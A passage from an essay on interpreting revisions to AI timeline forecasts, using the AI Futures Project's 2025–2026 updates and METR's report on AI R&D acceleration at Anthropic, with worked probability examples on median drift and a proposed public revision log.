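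The same post estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in April. Those figures aren't directly comparable either, because the group had dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, and had started grading the speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately. Progress may well have sped up, but part of the rise could come from the change in measures.

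METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, the result of 11 weeks' work by four researchers at the company. It led to several figures that are easy to confuse but measure different things. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement was that progress was about twice as fast. The AI Futures Project then calculated that AI was responsible for a speedup of about 1.7 times. The 1.7 figure is therefore not a downward revision of the 1.9 figure.

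Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published their November update. In August, even the model with Kokotajlo's parameters had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Such an unlikely result could mean that AI is improving much faster than the group thought, that its model was wrong, or that METR's estimate of 1.7 is too high. The group mostly drew the first two conclusions. When it kept only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date for Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Its simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

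In a sentence Mowshowitz quotes, Lifland said his median for Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. This is almost an ideal way to report a revision, because both dates are the same person's median for the same milestone. It only leaves out the assumption that nobody slows development down.

| Comparison | Is it like for like? |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's AGI median: 2028 (April 2025) to December 2030 (January 2026) | Yes |
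| Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median: late 2029 (December 2025) to mid-2028 (April 2026) | Yes |
| Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median: mid-2028 (April 2026) to November 2027 (August 2026) | Partly, because the August date explicitly assumes no slowdown |
| Automated Coder in November 2027 (August 2026) to Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (November 2026) | No, because the milestone changed |
| Superhuman AI Researcher: Kokotajlo's 50% before 2029 (August 2026) to "likely" in 2027 (November 2026) | Yes, though "likely" has no number |

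The years in the fourth row match, but they are for different milestones, so they don't show that Kokotajlo's forecast stayed the same. A researcher who can replace the world's best is a much harder milestone than a coder, and Kokotajlo's median for it had been the end of 2028. If he now thinks it will probably arrive during 2027, his median has moved at least a year earlier in three months.

The November range for TED-AI, a 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028, can't be compared directly with an earlier median. In January, however, Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 27% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, so his probability for arrival before 2028 was at most 27%. If the November range covers every author, he has since raised that probability to at least 35%. Some of the rise could come from November's assumption of no slowdown, which he didn't clearly make in January.

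The November post's title includes "Will Happen in 2027 After All", which could cause the same confusion the group complained about in January. "After all" suggests a return to an earlier prediction, but when *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was only the most likely year, and nobody had called it more likely than not. Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo's similar sentence, that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", without the assumption about a slowdown, which he had also left out. A condition in brackets in a long post is unlikely to be repeated in a short one, so it needs to be in the sentence that people will quote.

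### When nothing happens

A median moves later if time passes and the milestone doesn't arrive. Suppose the invented forecaster reaches 1 January 2030 without the milestone and without any other news. The original forecast gave a 23.2% chance of arrival by then. The forecaster can now rule those cases out and scale the remaining 76.8% back up to 100%:

P(arrived by *t*, given no arrival in the first 3 years) = (*F*(*t*) − 0.232) / 0.768,

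where *F*(*t*) is the original chance of arrival within *t* years. This reaches 50% when *F*(*t*) is 0.232 + 0.384, or 61.6%, which happens 8.8 years after the start. The median has moved from mid-2033 to October 2035.

| Years without arrival | Median, in years from 1 January 2027 | Median date | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | Mid-2033 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 6.7 | September 2033 | 5.7 |
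| 3 | 8.8 | October 2035 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 11.4 | June 2038 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 18.9 | November 2045 | 8.9 |

A forecaster can keep putting AGI the same number of years away without doing anything wrong, though people often complain about this. This forecaster would give the milestone about six more years in 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2032, because each year without arrival makes it more likely that the problem is a slow one. The probability of "never" also rises, from 5% to 6.5% after three years and 15% after ten.

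The calculation isolates the effect of time passing, but in practice forecasters always get other news as well. Three years of rapid AI progress that fell just short of the milestone would be very different from three years of stalled progress, and could easily move the median earlier.

The passage of time alone explains little of Kokotajlo's revisions in 2025. Suppose that in April he had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving before January 2026. When it didn't arrive, his median would have moved to the 52.5th percentile of his April forecast. If his cumulative probability was rising by 10 to 15 percentage points a year around that point, which seems plausible for someone with a median of 2028, that is a delay of two or three months. His median moved by two and a half years, so nearly all of the change came from evidence or second thoughts.

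### Revisions that nobody should see coming

A probability for a fixed date follows a stricter rule than a median does. A coherent forecaster can't expect, on average, to raise or lower that probability later, because expecting to would already be a reason to change it now.

The invented forecast gave a 47.5% chance of arrival by 1 January 2033. Three years without arrival cut that to 31.7%. This may look like a predictable fall, since the forecaster thought from the start that the milestone probably wouldn't arrive in three years. But there was also a 23.2% chance that it would, and then the probability would have jumped to 100%. The average of the two is

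0.232 × 100% + 0.768 × 31.7% = 47.5%,

exactly where it began. A likely small fall balances an unlikely large rise. This is the law of total probability again, with possible future news in place of scenarios.

Changes in a forecast's median need not average out to zero. The invented forecast's median begins at 6.4 years from the start. After three years, its average is 7.2 years from the start, counting early arrivals at their actual dates, so the forecaster should expect the median to drift later.

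A forecast's median can move later without any error, simply because time has passed and the event hasn't happened. A reader can check this by removing the probability the old forecast gave to dates that have already passed, rescaling the rest to total 100% and finding the new median. If the forecaster's new date is close to that median, the passage of time explains the change. If it isn't, the forecaster should be able to name the evidence, correction or change of method that accounts for the difference. It's a bad sign if they can't, and a worse one if they could have given the same reason a year earlier.

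Mowshowitz made this last complaint about the November updates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, arguing that anyone who changed their timelines a lot because of METR's report had probably made a mistake beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration for months, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Elsewhere, he asked what people had expected to read in a report from inside Anthropic.

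A large revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was a mistake. Someone who thought the companies were exaggerating, and gave a one-in-five chance that METR would confirm their claims, should have revised their forecast a lot when it did. They were wrong only if one in five was too low given what they knew at the time. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, which suggests that the result was less obvious than he makes it sound. His criticism is stronger against anyone who privately expected the report's findings but waited for the report before changing their published date.

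A long run of revisions in one direction is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's listed medians moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. That is suspicious, especially since the passage of time pushes medians later, but it is not conclusive. His median then moved later twice before moving earlier again. The subtitle of the April 2026 update says the forecasters had told readers they would be updating in both directions.

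### If 2027 passes quietly

The next big test of these forecasts may be a year in which nothing dramatic happens. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz warns that some people will then treat everyone who thought 2027 was possible as discredited. He thinks those people should lose some credibility, but not much, because half of all events come after the median even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. One gives Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and the other gives it 10%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the first had given that result a 40% chance and the second 90%, so the reader's trust in the first should fall from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%. If it does arrive, trust in the first should rise to 86%. Neither result would settle which forecaster is better, but an arrival would be stronger evidence.

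A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition is met. The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and its authors are campaigning for one. If governments or companies slow AI development in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, the forecast hasn't failed, because its condition wasn't met. This reasoning is sound, but it could also be used to excuse a wrong forecast, so forecasters should decide in advance what would count as a substantial slowdown.

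### Keeping a log

Most of these problems would be easier to solve if forecasters kept a public log of their revisions. Each entry should have a date and an author, name the milestone, and note any change in its definition. It should also identify the forecast date as a model's output or the author's own forecast, and repeat any assumptions. Every entry should report the same numbers, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the probability of "never", and the chance of arrival by one or two fixed calendar dates, such as the end of 2030. Fixed dates matter because they don't drift later as a median does.

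A report should show the new forecast beside the old one, and also show the old one updated only for the time that has passed. Suppose that on 1 January 2030, after faster progress than expected, the invented forecaster switches to a new lognormal curve. Its median wait is four years if the milestone arrives, and it keeps the same spread and the same 5% chance of "never".

| | Forecast of January 2027 | The same forecast after three years without arrival | New forecast, January 2030 |
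|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | September 2028 | October 2030 | February 2031 |
| Median | Mid-2033 | October 2035 | April 2034 |
| 90th percentile | April 2057 | Mid-2067 | March 2050 |
| Never | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Chance by 1 January 2033 | 47.5% | 31.7% | 36.7% |

The middle column shows that news about AI moved the expert's median for AGI a year and a half earlier, while the passage of time moved it later by more than that. A reporter who saw only the first and last columns would write that the expert had moved the forecast almost a year later.

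Forecasters should log the reasons for a change when they make it, before they forget them. The log should distinguish new evidence from corrected errors and changes of method, since only new evidence is about the world. Recording what the forecaster had expected to see also helps. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, does this well. He had thought there were fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, roughly 50% faster than the long-run rate, but without very large jumps. Readers can see from his account what would have moved his forecast the other way.

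The AI Futures Project already does much of this. It saves each author's forecasts on its website under the dates they were made, and the November post links to Kokotajlo's August forecast so readers can check what he used to think. It also planned to update every quarter, which is useful because someone who publishes only after striking news will leave out the small changes that quiet months should have made to the forecast. The project's list of posts shows that the schedule slipped, with the second update of 2026 coming out in mid-August, four and a half months after the first.

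An entry can be short. The invented forecaster's could read, "1 January 2030. This is my own forecast for the same milestone as before, with no conditions. My median is April 2034; previously it was mid-2033. Three years passing without the milestone would have moved it to October 2035, but AI has improved faster than I expected, so my median is a year and a half earlier than that."
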